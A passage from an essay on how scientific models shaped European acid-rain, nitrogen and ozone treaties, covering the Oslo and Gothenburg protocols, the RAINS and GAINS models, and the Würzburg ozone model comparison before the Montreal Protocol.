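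The protocol also contains evidence that some ceilings were weaker than the model's. It requires any party whose ceiling does not match the cheapest allocation for a 60% gap closure to "make every effort to undertake revised obligations", which negotiators would hardly have needed to include if every ceiling had matched. They made the ceilings binding but put the critical loads in an annex they described as recommendatory. If a party broke its ceiling, a committee could review the case and the other parties could call for action, but the text specifies no penalty.

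The protocol also contained smaller concessions. A country that had a very cold winter, a very dry summer and an unexpected loss of generating capacity in the same year could average its emissions over three years. Countries larger than 2 million square kilometres could accept an extra limit for only the region whose sulphur reached their neighbours. Only Canada listed such a region.

Comparing the ceilings with a second baseline, IIASA's 1992 figures, gives mixed results. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed ceilings for 2000 equal to the emissions they already planned. The ceilings for Greece and Portugal equalled IIASA's estimates of their emissions under existing policies. Greece's ceiling was 595,000 tonnes, almost 50% more than it emitted in 1980, although the protocol lists its cut as 0%. Germany's ceiling of 1.3 million tonnes was well above the roughly 750,000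 tonnes that Amann and colleagues had recorded as its plan.

Other countries went much further than they had intended in 1992. Norway had planned a 51% cut and committed to 76%. Italy went from 48% to 65%, and Poland from 29% to 37% for 2000, with further cuts to follow. For these countries, the negotiations did more than record existing policy, at least on paper. The comparison can't show how much of the change came from RAINS, pressure by other governments, or two more years of domestic policy.

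The European Community had its own ceiling, equal to the sum of its twelve members' ceilings and 62% below their 1980 emissions. The members' combined cut was therefore very close to the flat 60% that negotiators had started with, but the national ceilings ranged from an 83% cut in Germany to an increase in Greece.

Even that distribution may not come entirely from the model. A 1988 EC directive on large combustion plants had already set unequal targets for sulphur dioxide from existing plants. Klaassen reports that Germany, France, Belgium and the Netherlands were aiming for an eventual 70% cut and Britain for 60%, while Greece, Ireland and Portugal could emit more than in 1980. The countries rank similarly under the Oslo ceilings. Wind, soil and cost could account for some of the resemblance, but so could the same governments' earlier bargain over sulphur.

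### Spain as a latecomer

Countries that bring a pollution problem to international attention usually have their own models, equipment and experts by the time negotiations start. Latecomers face a policy that others have designed, and they tend to see it as a constraint on their development. Spain was in this position in the sulphur talks. Under existing plans, deposition on most of its territory would remain below the critical loads, so expensive controls on Spanish power stations would do fairly little for Spanish forests.

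Spain had already won special treatment inside the EC. The 1988 directive required the largest new coal plants elsewhere to remove about 90% of their sulphur. Until the end of 1999, Spain could authorise up to 2,000 megawatts of new plants that burned domestic coal and removed only 60%. Its limit for imported coal was also looser. In Oslo, Spain accepted a ceiling for 2000 that was only 7% below its 1990 emissions, but none for later years.

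Spain's complaint was about who should bear the cost, which the optimisation left open, and not about the science. The critical load approach suited Spain better than a flat 60% cut, which would have limited it to about 1.33 million tonnes a year instead of the 2.14 million it signed up to. Any model that counted damage to ecosystems was likely to lead to a smaller cut for Spain than for Germany. The cheapest plan from the 1987 version of RAINS had included no cut for Spain.

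The negotiators seem to have recognised the gap. The United Nations text calls for better models that take into account "an equitable distribution of abatement costs". It also allows two or more parties to meet their ceilings jointly, so one could pay for cuts in another, but only after the governing body had agreed on rules. Klaassen's simulations of emission trading suggest why those rules were hard to write. The damage from a tonne of sulphur depends on where it is emitted, so trades that saved money could leave some countries with more acid than they had been promised.

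### Patt's critique of critical loads

The main alternative to critical loads was cost-benefit analysis, which puts a monetary value on dead lakes and damaged forests and compares it with the cost of preventing the harm. Patt (1998), in *Analytic Frameworks and Politics*, found that European policymakers repeatedly looked into cost-benefit analysis but got little use out of the results. Critical loads then took its place. Patt argues that critical loads contained many of the same uncertainties and political decisions, but that for a time people saw them as less value-laden and more reliable. Officials who wanted to act quickly ignored or overlooked these problems.

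IIASA's 1992 paper contains much evidence for this view. Different countries had mapped different species and ecosystems. The modellers measured protection as a percentage of the mapped area in each square, so a small patch of forest in one square could count as much as a large one in another. They also adjusted the critical loads for alkaline dust and for the nutrients that plants take up. In several squares, this adjustment produced critical loads below zero, which no cut in emissions could satisfy. The modellers dropped the adjustment in those squares after consulting the mapping centre.

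These were reasonable repairs to imperfect data, and a specialist could dispute them on technical grounds. The more important choices, to allow 5% of ecosystems to go unprotected and to close 60% of the gap instead of 50% or 80%, could not be derived from soil measurements. They required a judgment about how much protection was worth paying for. Cost-benefit analysis requires the same judgment, but Oslo's negotiators made it without putting a monetary value on protection.

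Supporters of critical loads can fairly reply that experts from rival governments can check a chemical limit for soil water, but would have been far less likely to agree on the value of a Norwegian trout. The protocol also acknowledges some limits of the science. It defines critical loads "according to present knowledge" and provides for regular reviews, the first by 1997. Patt accepts that critical loads contributed significantly to policy.

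The critique therefore weakens the claim that critical loads were neutral more than it weakens the claim that they were useful. Delegates knew that the 60% was negotiable because they had negotiated it, but they may have been less aware of choices like the 5%, which were already built into the map they received.

### How much the protocol reduced emissions

Hordijk and Amann (2007) report that Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions had fallen by more than 60% in twenty years, and they credit the Oslo Protocol with contributing to the sharp drop in the 1990s. Their chart divides Europe's avoided emissions among changes in the fuel mix, more efficient technology, and equipment added to remove sulphur. Companies rarely install sulphur-removal equipment unless a pollution rule requires it, but they may switch from coal to gas because gas is cheaper.

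In the East, the economic collapse was probably the largest cause of the fall in emissions. Forster (2010), in *Common versus Differentiated Goals in the Face of Between-Country Inequities*, a student paper, sorts countries into groups and finds that emissions in the eastern groups began falling faster after 1989, when industrial output was shrinking and years before anyone signed the protocol. Most western countries had been cutting emissions at a steady rate since 1980, and the members of the protocol as a whole kept cutting at about the same rate after 1994. This doesn't prove that the protocol had no effect, since the cheap cuts come first and keeping up the pace gets harder, but it puts the burden of proof on those who claim a large effect.

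Much of what Oslo required was already law for EC members. Besides the limits on power stations, a directive of March 1993 lowered the permitted sulphur content of diesel to 0.05% from 1996, and the protocol's standards for plants and fuels were similar to the Community's. The Air Convention may still have influenced these countries. Klaassen traces the directive on power stations partly to alarm over damaged forests, which also drove the acid rain talks. The same governments were negotiating both sets of rules in response to the same evidence, so the two are hard to separate.

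In *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, the economists Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007) estimated that the Oslo protocol had reduced its members' emissions by around 4% a year and the Helsinki protocol by around 3%. They used emissions from 30 European countries between 1960 and 2002, and compared how the yearly change in emissions shifted after a protocol in countries that had ratified it and in countries that had not. To see how often chance alone would produce a similar result, they invented 1,000 sets of placebo protocols with random members and dates.

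The effect disappeared in the published version, where Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011) allowed each country's emissions to follow its own curved path over time and found no significant effect of either protocol. Allowing for these paths matters because countries choose whether to join. If a government signs because its emissions are already falling faster every year, the acceleration looks like an effect of the treaty in a simpler model. Isaksen (2018) reports that other recent studies also find no effect of Helsinki on sulphur emissions.

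The later result is more convincing, but it also has weaknesses. The curve in the statistical model could absorb the effect of a treaty that changed a country's emissions gradually. The 2007 paper also explicitly assumes that countries did not start adjusting before they signed. Oslo's ceilings were under discussion for years, so some governments may well have acted early. Countries outside the protocol had access to the same maps and calculations as its members. If the shared science persuaded both groups to cut emissions, a comparison between them would not detect that effect.

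In *The Oslo Protocol on sulfur reduction*, Finus and Tjøtta (2003) compared the ceilings with two calculated benchmarks: the Nash equilibrium, in which each country chooses its cuts considering only its own costs and benefits, and the set of cuts that would be best for all the countries together. They concluded that Oslo was not a major advance by these standards. They also found that governments could not have agreed on stricter targets, because each would have had too strong an incentive to leave the cutting to others. On this analysis, a more accurate version of RAINS could have led to a better division of the cuts but not to much deeper ones.

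## The Gothenburg Protocol from 1999 to its current revision

The Oslo Protocol dealt only with sulphur. In Gothenburg, Sweden, on 30 November 1999, governments adopted a broader successor that set national emission ceilings for 2010 on four pollutants. It aimed to reduce acidification, eutrophication and ground-level ozone together. Eutrophication occurs when nitrogen over-fertilises land and water, so that a few fast-growing plants crowd out the rest. Ground-level ozone harms lungs and crops.

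| Pollutant | Main sources | Acidification | Eutrophication | Ground-level ozone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | Coal and oil | yes | no | no |
| Nitrogen oxides | Traffic, power stations | yes | yes | yes |
| Ammonia | Manure, fertiliser | yes | yes | no |
| Volatile organic compounds | Solvents, fuel vapour | no | no | yes |

Cleaner lorry exhausts reduce all three kinds of damage, so a separate treaty for each would have undervalued them. A joint calculation gives full credit for such a measure. In simplified form, RAINS searched for the emissions that would

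minimise the sum of Cᵢₚ(Eᵢₚ) over every country i and pollutant p

subject to three limits at each receptor: one on acid from sulphur, nitrogen oxides and ammonia, one on nitrogen from the last two, and one on ozone from nitrogen oxides and organic compounds.

This gave delegates more to trade. A country with expensive sulphur controls could offer to cut more of its farm emissions instead, and one whose lakes had recovered might still want its neighbours to reduce ozone. But it also made delegates more dependent on the model. The calculation behind the 30% sulphur cut had taken an afternoon and an evening in Munich, whereas nobody could work out by hand how a new price for manure tanks in one country might change the sulphur ceiling in another.

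According to TFIAM's *Chairs report* (2025), from the Air Convention's task force on integrated assessment modelling, the cheapest plan for meeting a human health target allows slightly more sulphur emissions when a biodiversity target is added. Sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and ammonia help to form fine particles, which damage health. Protecting biodiversity requires deeper cuts in nitrogen emissions. Those cuts also reduce fine particles, so the health target can be met with less control of sulphur.

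Ozone is harder still to model, because it doesn't respond in proportion to emissions. Fresh nitrogen oxides from traffic destroy some of the ozone around them, so cutting these emissions can raise ozone levels in a city. Modellers have to add nonlinear relationships for such places, whereas fixed coefficients were enough for sulphur.

### What governments signed in 1999

The European Union was negotiating its own ceilings at the same time. In June 1999, the European Commission took its proposed ceilings for the fifteen member states from a scenario produced with the RAINS model. The protocol's negotiators were working from closely related RAINS scenarios. The member states then agreed to weaker limits in both negotiations.

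| Pollutant | EU emissions in 1990 | RAINS scenario for 2010 | Gothenburg ceiling for 2010 | EU directive of 2001, for 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | 16,436 | 3,634 | 4,059 | 3,850 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 13,161 | 5,923 | 6,671 | 6,519 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 15,353 | 5,581 | 6,600 | 6,510 |
| Ammonia | 3,671 | 2,827 | 3,129 | 3,110 |

*Thousand tonnes a year for the fifteen members together.*

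In the protocol, the EU accepted 97% of the sulphur cut in the scenario and about 90% of the cuts in nitrogen oxides and organic compounds, but only 64% of the cut in ammonia, most of which comes from farms. These shares somewhat overstate the protocol's effect, since existing laws would have delivered part of the cuts anyway. The ranking is more informative because it shows that governments followed the model most closely on sulphur, the pollutant they had regulated longest.

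The national figures vary more. France agreed to a sulphur ceiling of 400,000 tonnes, compared with 218,000 in the scenario, and Britain agreed to 625,000, compared with 497,000. The Netherlands and Sweden accepted the scenario's figures exactly, and Italy accepted a lower ceiling, 500,000 tonnes rather than 566,000. For ammonia, Germany's ceiling was a third above the scenario's figure.

The directive's limits were slightly stricter than the protocol's for all four pollutants. Its sulphur limit was about midway between the protocol's and the scenario's, but the other three were much closer to the protocol's. The governments knew the scenario's limits when they agreed to weaker ones in both the protocol and the directive. The EU's court could rule against a member that broke the directive.

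The United States also signed the protocol but had no ceiling derived from RAINS, which did not cover North America. A 1990 law had already capped sulphur dioxide emissions from American power stations and let companies trade allowances under the cap. Under such trading, companies make the cheap cuts without a central calculation of each plant's costs, but the cuts are not directed to where acid does the most harm.

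### The 2012 amendment

When governments amended the protocol in May 2012, they replaced fixed ceilings with percentage cuts from 2005 levels by 2020. Unlike a ceiling, a percentage still makes sense after a country discovers a source it had failed to count, as long as it corrects the figures for both years. The amendment also added fine particles (PM2.5), which measure less than 2.5 micrometres across. The EU promised to cut sulphur dioxide by 59%, nitrogen oxides by 42%, organic compounds by 28%, fine particles by 22% and ammonia, which again had the weakest limit, by 6%.

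Schucht (2026), who co-chairs the modelling task force, recalls in *Policy brief on potential targets to reduce risks for health and ecosystems* that the modellers had calculated at least 50 scenarios before the delegates found one they could accept as a basis for negotiation. In the sequence Schucht describes, countries first check their own data, then choose a collective level of ambition, see the cheapest way to reach it, and look for an acceptable distribution of the effort. They pick a scenario and start negotiating commitments only after these steps, and they may reject the result and begin again. With so many scenarios, a delegation could probably find one that suited it, so choosing among them was already part of the bargaining.

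Ratification was slow. UNECE's *Report on the review of the Protocol to Abate Acidification, Eutrophication* (2022) dates the amendment's entry into force to 7 October 2019, less than three months before its target year began. According to a count republished by DevelopmentAid, the amended protocol had 28 parties, including the United States and Canada, when governments decided in December 2023 to revise it again.

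### The 2040 goal and the GAINS model

The current revision covers eight main subjects, including new emission cuts, ammonia, methane and black carbon (soot). One proposal is a collective goal of halving the damage from air pollution to health and ecosystems between 2015 and 2040. *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision*, by the environmental group AirClim, describes this as the overarching objective that governments agreed on in December 2025. But the convention's governing body also asked for calculations for reductions of about 40% to 60%, so the goal is less settled than that description suggests. A year earlier, the governing body had decided that the collective goal should be aspirational and that national commitments need not match it.

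IIASA, the convention's official modelling centre, does the calculations with GAINS, the successor to RAINS, which also covers the health effects of fine particles. The modellers project emissions under existing policies (the baseline). They also calculate what emissions would be if every country used the cleanest equipment in the database without scrapping cars or boilers early. The optimisation can only choose emission levels between these two.

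The choice of base year alone can determine whether a government must do more to meet a goal. TFIAM/CIAM's *Policy brief on potential targets to reduce risks for health and ecosystems* (2024) reports that the EU and its closest neighbours would meet the goal without further measures if it were measured from 2005. The parties preferred 2015 because several countries outside the protocol have no reliable data for 2005. The later base year also makes the target more demanding.

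For the EU, GAINS takes much of its energy forecast from a model called PRIMES and its farming forecast from one called CAPRI. The European Commission uses both, but it had not published the activity data behind the energy scenarios when the task force met in April 2025. The task force complained that parties could not verify emissions in GAINS without knowing how much economic activity the model assumed. It had also asked for the data in previous years. In the 1980s, the RAINS modellers let users enter their own energy forecasts, so in this respect the shared model has become harder for users to check.

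National forecasts can differ from those in GAINS by enough to matter. At the next meeting, in April 2026, the Dutch delegation reported that its national forecast assumed fewer livestock, and so less ammonia, than GAINS did. Germany's forecast of nitrogen oxide emissions was higher than the one in GAINS, which assumed less driving and a faster move away from fossil fuels in industry. IIASA cannot adjust the PRIMES and CAPRI forecasts itself, as TFIAM's *Chairs report* (2026) notes, so a government that disputes them has to contact the teams that produce them.

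### Static or dynamic population

The modellers measure the risk to health as the number of early deaths from fine particles per 100,000 people. Population growth does not affect this rate, but ageing does, because older people are more likely to die from pollution. The calculation for 2040 uses the number and ages of people in the base year if the population is "static", and the United Nations projection of both for 2040 if it is "dynamic".

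An invented example shows how much this can change the result. Suppose pollution kills 10 in every 100,000 people under 65 each year and 200 in every 100,000 over that age. If 20% of the population is over 65, the overall rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 200 = 48, and halving it means reaching 24. If the risk at each age falls in proportion to pollution, a static calculation requires a 50% cut in pollution. But if the share of people over 65 rises to 30%, the rate at the original pollution level becomes 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 200 = 67, and reaching 24 requires a 64% cut. A 50% cut would leave the rate at 33.5.

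The GAINS results support the same conclusion. According to TFIAM/CIAM's October 2024 brief, if the population is static, existing policies would lower the risk by roughly a quarter by 2040, about half of the 50% target. New measures would have to supply the rest, and a larger share once ageing is included. A related calculation, which counts deaths and allows for both population growth and ageing, finds that existing policies would reduce deaths by little more than 20% even by 2050. According to the brief, the 50% target was still feasible for the region as a whole, but not in every country.

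Governments changed their minds about whether to use a static or a dynamic population. TFIAM's *Overview of comments on the Policy Brief* (July 2024) reports that discussions among both modellers and negotiators favoured a dynamic population, and countries still held that view in October. A year later, some delegations wanted to see both versions. By December 2025, the parties that planned to derive their commitments from the model preferred a static population, according to *Revision of the Gothenburg Protocol* by Spranger (2026), who chairs the working group that conducts the negotiations. Dynamic versions could continue for information if there was money for them.

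In May 2026, the EU went further and asked for a static population in every main scenario. In its statement, in the Council of the EU's *Convention on Long Range Transboundary Air Pollution (CLRTAP)* (2026), the EU warned of "scenario fatigue" and proposed leaving ageing and fairness between countries to separate analyses after the main scenarios are finished. That would save time, but delegates would become attached to a set of numbers before they saw how ageing changed them.

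One reasonable argument for the static version is that a government can control its power stations but not the age of its citizens, and a target that gets harder as people live longer seems to punish it for success in other areas. AirClim objects that ageing will still affect how many people die, and expects the static version to require only modest commitments from the EU beyond its current laws. This gives the EU an interest in the choice, but doesn't prove that the interest explains its position.

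AirClim also suggests avoiding the problem by keeping the static population and raising the target to 60%. In the invented example, a static target of 64% would require exactly the same cut in pollution as a dynamic target of 50%. Because changing the population method has much the same effect as changing the target, governments that disagree about the method may really be disagreeing about how much to cut. It would be more honest to argue about the percentage, which everyone can see.

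The modelling task force took a middle position in its May 2026 report, accepting a static population for setting targets but not for cost-benefit analysis. GAINS derives costs from the activity of a changing future population, so comparing them with the health benefits for an unchanging population would be inconsistent. In the preliminary analysis, benefits exceeded costs in every scenario. Negotiators largely set aside cost-benefit analysis in favour of critical loads in the 1990s, but the parties now want it alongside the other calculations.

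### Which ecosystems to protect

Governments face a similar choice about protecting ecosystems from nitrogen. For each type of habitat, scientists give a range of nitrogen loads within which damage may begin. Using the bottom of the range protects the most sensitive ecosystems but requires much larger cuts in ammonia. Governments can halve the damage more cheaply if they use the middle. The governing body asked the modellers to use the bottom of the range, but AirClim describes the question as unresolved.

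The 2026 results show that four types of grassland would miss a 50% reduction when measured against the minimum, even with the technical measures available in GAINS. Most other habitats could reach it. A Europe-wide average across ecosystems would therefore not show that some of those nitrogen threatens most would fall short.

Twelve countries also submitted their own critical loads in early 2025. Except for Norway's, these were generally higher, and so less strict, than the minimum in the common European data. The old motive to exaggerate sensitivity may be weaker for ammonia, because strict critical loads could oblige a country to regulate its own farmers. The task force recommended using the common data to set targets and the national data to test the results, which limits how far a government can influence its own obligations through the critical loads it submits.

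These disputes support the political scientist Karin Bäckstrand's argument in *What Can Nature Withstand?* (2001) that scientists and policymakers developed the critical load together, rather than scientists establishing it first and diplomats then applying it. In *Moving Boundaries in Transboundary Air Pollution* (2006), Willemijn Tuinstra, Leen Hordijk and Carolien Kroeze similarly describe the convention's science and policy as "co-produced", with participants repeatedly renegotiating which questions belong to experts and which to governments.

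Within two years, the population question went from a technical choice of indicator to a decision by the governing body. Hordijk helped to create RAINS, so the second study is partly an insider's account, but the current dispute fits it well. The dispute also suggests that a modelling centre can't protect its neutrality simply by keeping out of politics, because it may not know in advance which of its assumptions governments will contest.

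### Countries outside the protocol

Many of the cheapest remaining cuts in fine particles are in the western Balkans, eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia. Several countries there have never joined the protocol. A least-cost plan for the whole region would therefore rely heavily on cuts by countries that are poorer than the EU and have not agreed to make any.

The protocol's technical annexes are one of the main obstacles. They set emission limits for many kinds of factories, vehicles and fuels, and the EU acknowledges in its statement that their number and detail discourage ratification. Some countries also lack emission inventories good enough to support a percentage commitment. Countries with modern rules may still struggle to turn them into workable permits for factories, a problem that Pollution Online's *UNECE And Czechia Showcase Practical Industrial Pollution Control To Support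 Action* (2026) describes among countries modernising their systems.

The modellers have tried several ways to spread the cost more evenly. One caps each country's extra spending at a share of its national income. According to Schucht, a cap of 0.5% raises the total cost by about 3%, and one of 0.22% by about 18%. No solution exists with a cap below 0.21% if the plan has to protect both health and biodiversity. TFIAM's 2025 report found that even with a cap of about 0.2%, the highest cost to a country relative to its income would be 100 times the lowest.

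Another method requires every country to use the same share of its remaining technical potential to cut pollution. The modellers also call this gap closure, but here the gap is between the baseline and the lowest achievable level, not between deposition and a critical load. In the 2024 brief, this method made the target 30% more expensive to meet. A third method sets different goals for different regions, such as a 55% reduction in health risk in the EU and its closest neighbours and 45% in eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia.

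The task force reported in 2026 that none of these methods had gained much support from decision-makers. The optimisation used at Oslo had no rule for who should pay. GAINS now has several such rules and can estimate what each would cost. Governments still have not chosen one, so evidently a lack of calculations was not what held them back.

The offers to countries outside the protocol mostly concern the form of the obligations. The EU has proposed simpler annexes that cover only the most important sources, with more detailed advice in guidance documents. Countries with poor emissions inventories could start with interim commitments, which GAINS might help to set, and replace them once their data improved. They might also get more time for existing plants. The EU still wants some minimum standards, because it fears that percentage commitments alone could be "toothless". Britain has argued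 that the rules on farming should be voluntary guidance.

Eastern countries also receive practical help. In October 2025, German funding paid for eastern delegates to attend a technical meeting in Stockholm, according to TFTEI (2025), the convention's task force on control technology and its costs. In the summer of 2026, officials from Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine went to Prague to study how Czechia writes pollution permits.

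In December 2025, the governing body also paused preparations for talks on commitments so that national experts could check the baseline with IIASA. These checks follow the model of the bilateral sessions that built trust in RAINS, but it is unclear how many of the countries with the most to check can take part. Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Russia and Serbia sent experts to the modelling task force's meeting in April 2025. None of the five is listed as represented a year later, though Türkiye is.

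Because of the pause, talks on emission commitments were to start, but not finish, at a meeting of heads of delegation in Leiden, the Netherlands, on 5–7 October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2026) shows that the EU was preparing a joint position on the commitments, the technical annexes and the rules for farming. All the subjects of the revision are on the agenda for the governing body's session of 7–10 December, and the EU supports extending the negotiations to 2028.

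## Ozone models and the Montreal Protocol of 1987

The governments that negotiated the Montreal Protocol had several models of the atmosphere, but none that calculated each country's costs, as RAINS did. They still agreed within nine months, from December 1986 to September 1987, to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Throughout those months, scientists disagreed about what had caused the largest ozone loss yet observed, which no model had predicted.

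### How chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone

Chemists developed the first chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) in 1928 to replace the hazardous gases in home refrigerators. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans, foams, air conditioners and solvents. According to UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports* (1999), a review from the UN Environment Programme, CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades to centuries. That is long enough for them to reach the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the ozone. Ultraviolet light breaks them up there, and the chlorine they release destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

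Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom is not used up when it reacts with ozone, so it can break down thousands of ozone molecules. Bromine, which comes from the halons in fire extinguishers, is many times more effective at destroying ozone.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California published this hypothesis in June 1974. According to *The Hole Story* (1992), an opinionated article in *Reason* magazine, they predicted a loss of 7 to 13% of stratospheric ozone over a century. In 1982, the US National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual loss of 5 to 9%, according to a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. By 1984, *Reason* reports, the academy thought total ozone might even increase by 1%.

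The estimates of ozone loss changed partly because researchers kept revising the chemistry. They also depended on forecasts for other gases, since more methane or carbon dioxide in the air reduces the calculated loss. Pielke and Betsill (1997), in *Policy for science for policy*, describe how the 1982 estimate helped members of Congress who tried unsuccessfully to end the government's duty to regulate CFCs. As late as 1985, nobody could clearly distinguish a loss caused by CFCs from natural variation, so governments had to decide whether to restrict useful products based mainly on calculations of damage.

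### Ozone depletion potential

The chemicals differ greatly in how much harm a tonne of each does. To compare them, scientists use the ozone depletion potential (ODP):

ODP of a chemical = ozone destroyed by 1 kg of it ÷ ozone destroyed by 1 kg of CFC-11

A chemical's ozone depletion potential (ODP) depends on how much of it reaches the stratosphere and how efficiently it destroys ozone there. Multiplying the chemical's production by its ODP gives the equivalent amount in tonnes of CFC-11. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group on the Work of Its Third Session* (1987) lists the values that scientists advising the negotiators agreed on in April 1987.

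| Chemical | World production in 1985 (thousand tonnes) | ODP | Weighted production | Share of weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 340 | 1.0 | 340 | 31% |
| CFC-12 | 440 | 1.0 | 440 | 40% |
| CFC-113 | 160 | 0.8 | 128 | 12% |
| Halon-1301 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Halon-1211 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 3% |
| Methyl chloroform | 550 | 0.1 | 55 | 5% |
| CFC-22 | 210 | 0.05 | 10.5 | 1% |

*The last two columns are calculations from the working group's figures.*

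Methyl chloroform accounts for only 5% of the weighted total, although industry produced more of it than any other chemical in the table. Halon-1301 accounts for almost twice that share with a fiftieth of the tonnage.

With these weights, negotiators could set one limit for a basket of chemicals. Suppose a country makes 60,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50,000 tonnes of CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics. Its weighted total is 60,000 + 0.8 × 50,000 = 100,000 tonnes. If it has to halve that total, it can stop making CFC-113 and cut CFC-11 to 50,000 tonnes, or keep making all its CFC-113 and cut CFC-11 to 10,000 tonnes. Separate limits would force it to halve both, even if its electronics factories had no other solvent. A basket also prevents manufacturers from escaping a limit on CFC-11 by switching to CFC-114, which is just as harmful.

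A chemical's ozone depletion potential (ODP) is the ozone loss it causes relative to the loss caused by the same mass of CFC-11. This ratio is easier to agree on than a forecast of ozone loss because many errors in a model affect the estimates for both chemicals alike. Two American models gave CFC-113 an ODP of 0.84 and 0.78. They differed more on halon-1301, at 8 and 11.4, and its true ODP rises with the amount of chlorine already in the stratosphere. The working group chose 10 for halon-1301 and marked the value as preliminary.

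Canada wanted to base automatic controls on such weights. Under its proposal, described in UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group on the Work of Its Second Session* (1987), a chemical would move to the list for immediate regulation once its production and use exceeded 2% of the global emission limit.

### The Würzburg comparison

Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985 but could not agree on any controls. At the last moment, the United States and its allies proposed a resolution to reopen talks, with 1987 as the target for a binding protocol. UNEP would first hold a workshop to develop "a more common understanding" of the problem, including the costs and effects of possible controls. European industry opposed the resolution and many governments were unenthusiastic, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay that draws on a history by Richard Benedick, the chief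 American negotiator.

UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) also published a major scientific assessment in early 1986 of what researchers knew by 1985. WMO says that hundreds of scientists from developed and developing countries produced its assessments from this period, and that both ozone treaties were based on them. WMO is crediting its own work, but the assessments did give governments a common account of the chemistry. Delegates still needed to know what each proposed control would achieve.

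In Vienna in February 1987, the United States presented an analysis by its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The analysis used a single simplified model, and the other delegations had no comparable results to check it against. So UNEP invited modellers to Würzburg, West Germany, on 9 and 10 April. UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer Change* (1987) records that they had run their models on the same emission scenarios, which the EPA had prepared from the treaty's draft text.

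The comparison covered five models: the simplified one, the full model it was based on, another American model, and one each from Belgium and Norway. Four treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, while the Norwegian one also distinguished latitudes. In a scenario where developed countries froze CFC-11 and CFC-12 at 1986 levels with 80% compliance, the calculated loss of ozone by 2050 ranged from 6.1 to 10.2%. With a true worldwide freeze of the main CFCs and halons at 1990 levels, the calculated loss was less than 2%.

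The models' estimates of how much chlorine would build up in the stratosphere over about 70 years differed by less than 10%, but their estimates of ozone loss differed by up to a factor of two. The experts warned that even this much agreement on ozone did not prove the results accurate, because the models treated the chemistry in similar ways and a new discovery could change all of them at once. Nobody had adequately tested any of the models against the real atmosphere.

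The choice of scenario mattered more than the choice of model. The EPA had assumed that developing countries would rapidly increase their use of CFCs and halons, up to 2.5 times the world average per person. Even in its strictest scenario for developed countries, in which they all halved their use, world emissions of CFC-11 rose from 298,000 tonnes in 1985 to 657,000 in 2050. The result depended heavily on how much developing countries already used, which the experts described as uncertain. They asked for additional runs with developing countries' share set at either 25% or 10%. These runs, in UNEP's addendum to the Würzburg report (1987), confirmed that the choice of share strongly affected future ozone losses.

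The meeting was only partly a joint effort. Four of the seven experts were American, and the others came from Belgium, Britain and Norway. Japan complained that it had not been invited. No expert from a developing country took part, although the results depended mostly on assumptions about developing countries.

### What the comparison changed in the talks

Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's director, told the negotiators in Geneva on 27 April that the February meeting had worried him because European and American delegates had left it with quite different predictions. After Würzburg, he said, nobody could oppose regulation by saying that scientists disagreed. His colleague Peter Usher added that delegates could now use one representative model to test any proposal. The Würzburg comparison had in effect made the simplified American model a shared one, even though no other government had helped to build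 it.

Tolba overstated the scientific case, since agreement among similar models is weak evidence that they are right. But the comparison countered the suspicion that Washington had picked an alarming model, because the simplified model predicted somewhat less ozone loss than the other one-dimensional models in every scenario compared.

The experts' findings most weakened the position of the European Community and Japan, which had wanted the treaty to cover only CFC-11 and CFC-12. The experts found that under such a treaty, growth in CFC-113 would keep chlorine rising. In Geneva, most delegations accepted a freeze on CFC-113 as well, and agreed to count the chemicals together. The Community still cautioned that its offer applied only to CFC-11 and CFC-12.

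The Würzburg meeting probably contributed less to the Community's acceptance of cuts. The Community had already said in February that some reduction might be a sensible precaution. In Geneva it offered an automatic 20% cut and said that the chairman's draft text had helped it greatly. The model comparison also gave opponents of the deep cuts proposed by Washington some support for arguing that a real worldwide freeze would keep ozone losses small.

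At the Geneva meeting, representatives of European CFC producers shifted their criticism to the EPA's growth rates and its figures for developing countries, while an EPA official said he thought the growth rates were too low. The dispute was now about future sales of refrigerators and solvents, which atmospheric scientists had no special expertise in predicting.

### The ozone hole

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported that around half the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring. The models had predicted losses of a few per cent over many decades. In June 1986, two research groups proposed that the loss was caused by chlorine reactions on polar cloud particles, which the models did not include, while other scientists suspected that unusual winds were the cause.

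Negotiators largely set the Antarctic ozone hole aside. Argentina raised it in February 1987, noting that the loss extended almost to its southern border. But delegates bargained over the results of the Würzburg scenarios, which dealt with gradual global change. Setting the hole aside was defensible while its cause was in dispute, because a treaty that relied on it would have been discredited if the cause had turned out to be the weather.

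A US-led expedition released its first findings on 30 September, two weeks after governments had adopted the protocol. According to the US State Department's *Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a cable to its embassies, Antarctic ozone in mid-September was about 15% below the previous record low. The evidence strongly suggested that both chemistry and weather were involved.

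The five models had therefore agreed with one another while all missing the most important process, much as the Würzburg experts had warned could happen. The error made the danger look smaller than it was. If the models had instead overstated the danger, their shared results would have helped delegates agree just as much, and governments would have given up useful chemicals for little benefit.

The ozone hole may have influenced the delegates even though their calculations left it out. Satellite images of it appeared in Senate hearings and in presentations to diplomats. The Würzburg experts advised that the protocol might need a way to respond quickly to unexpected changes, and governments provided for regular reviews by expert panels.

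### How governments arrived at 50%

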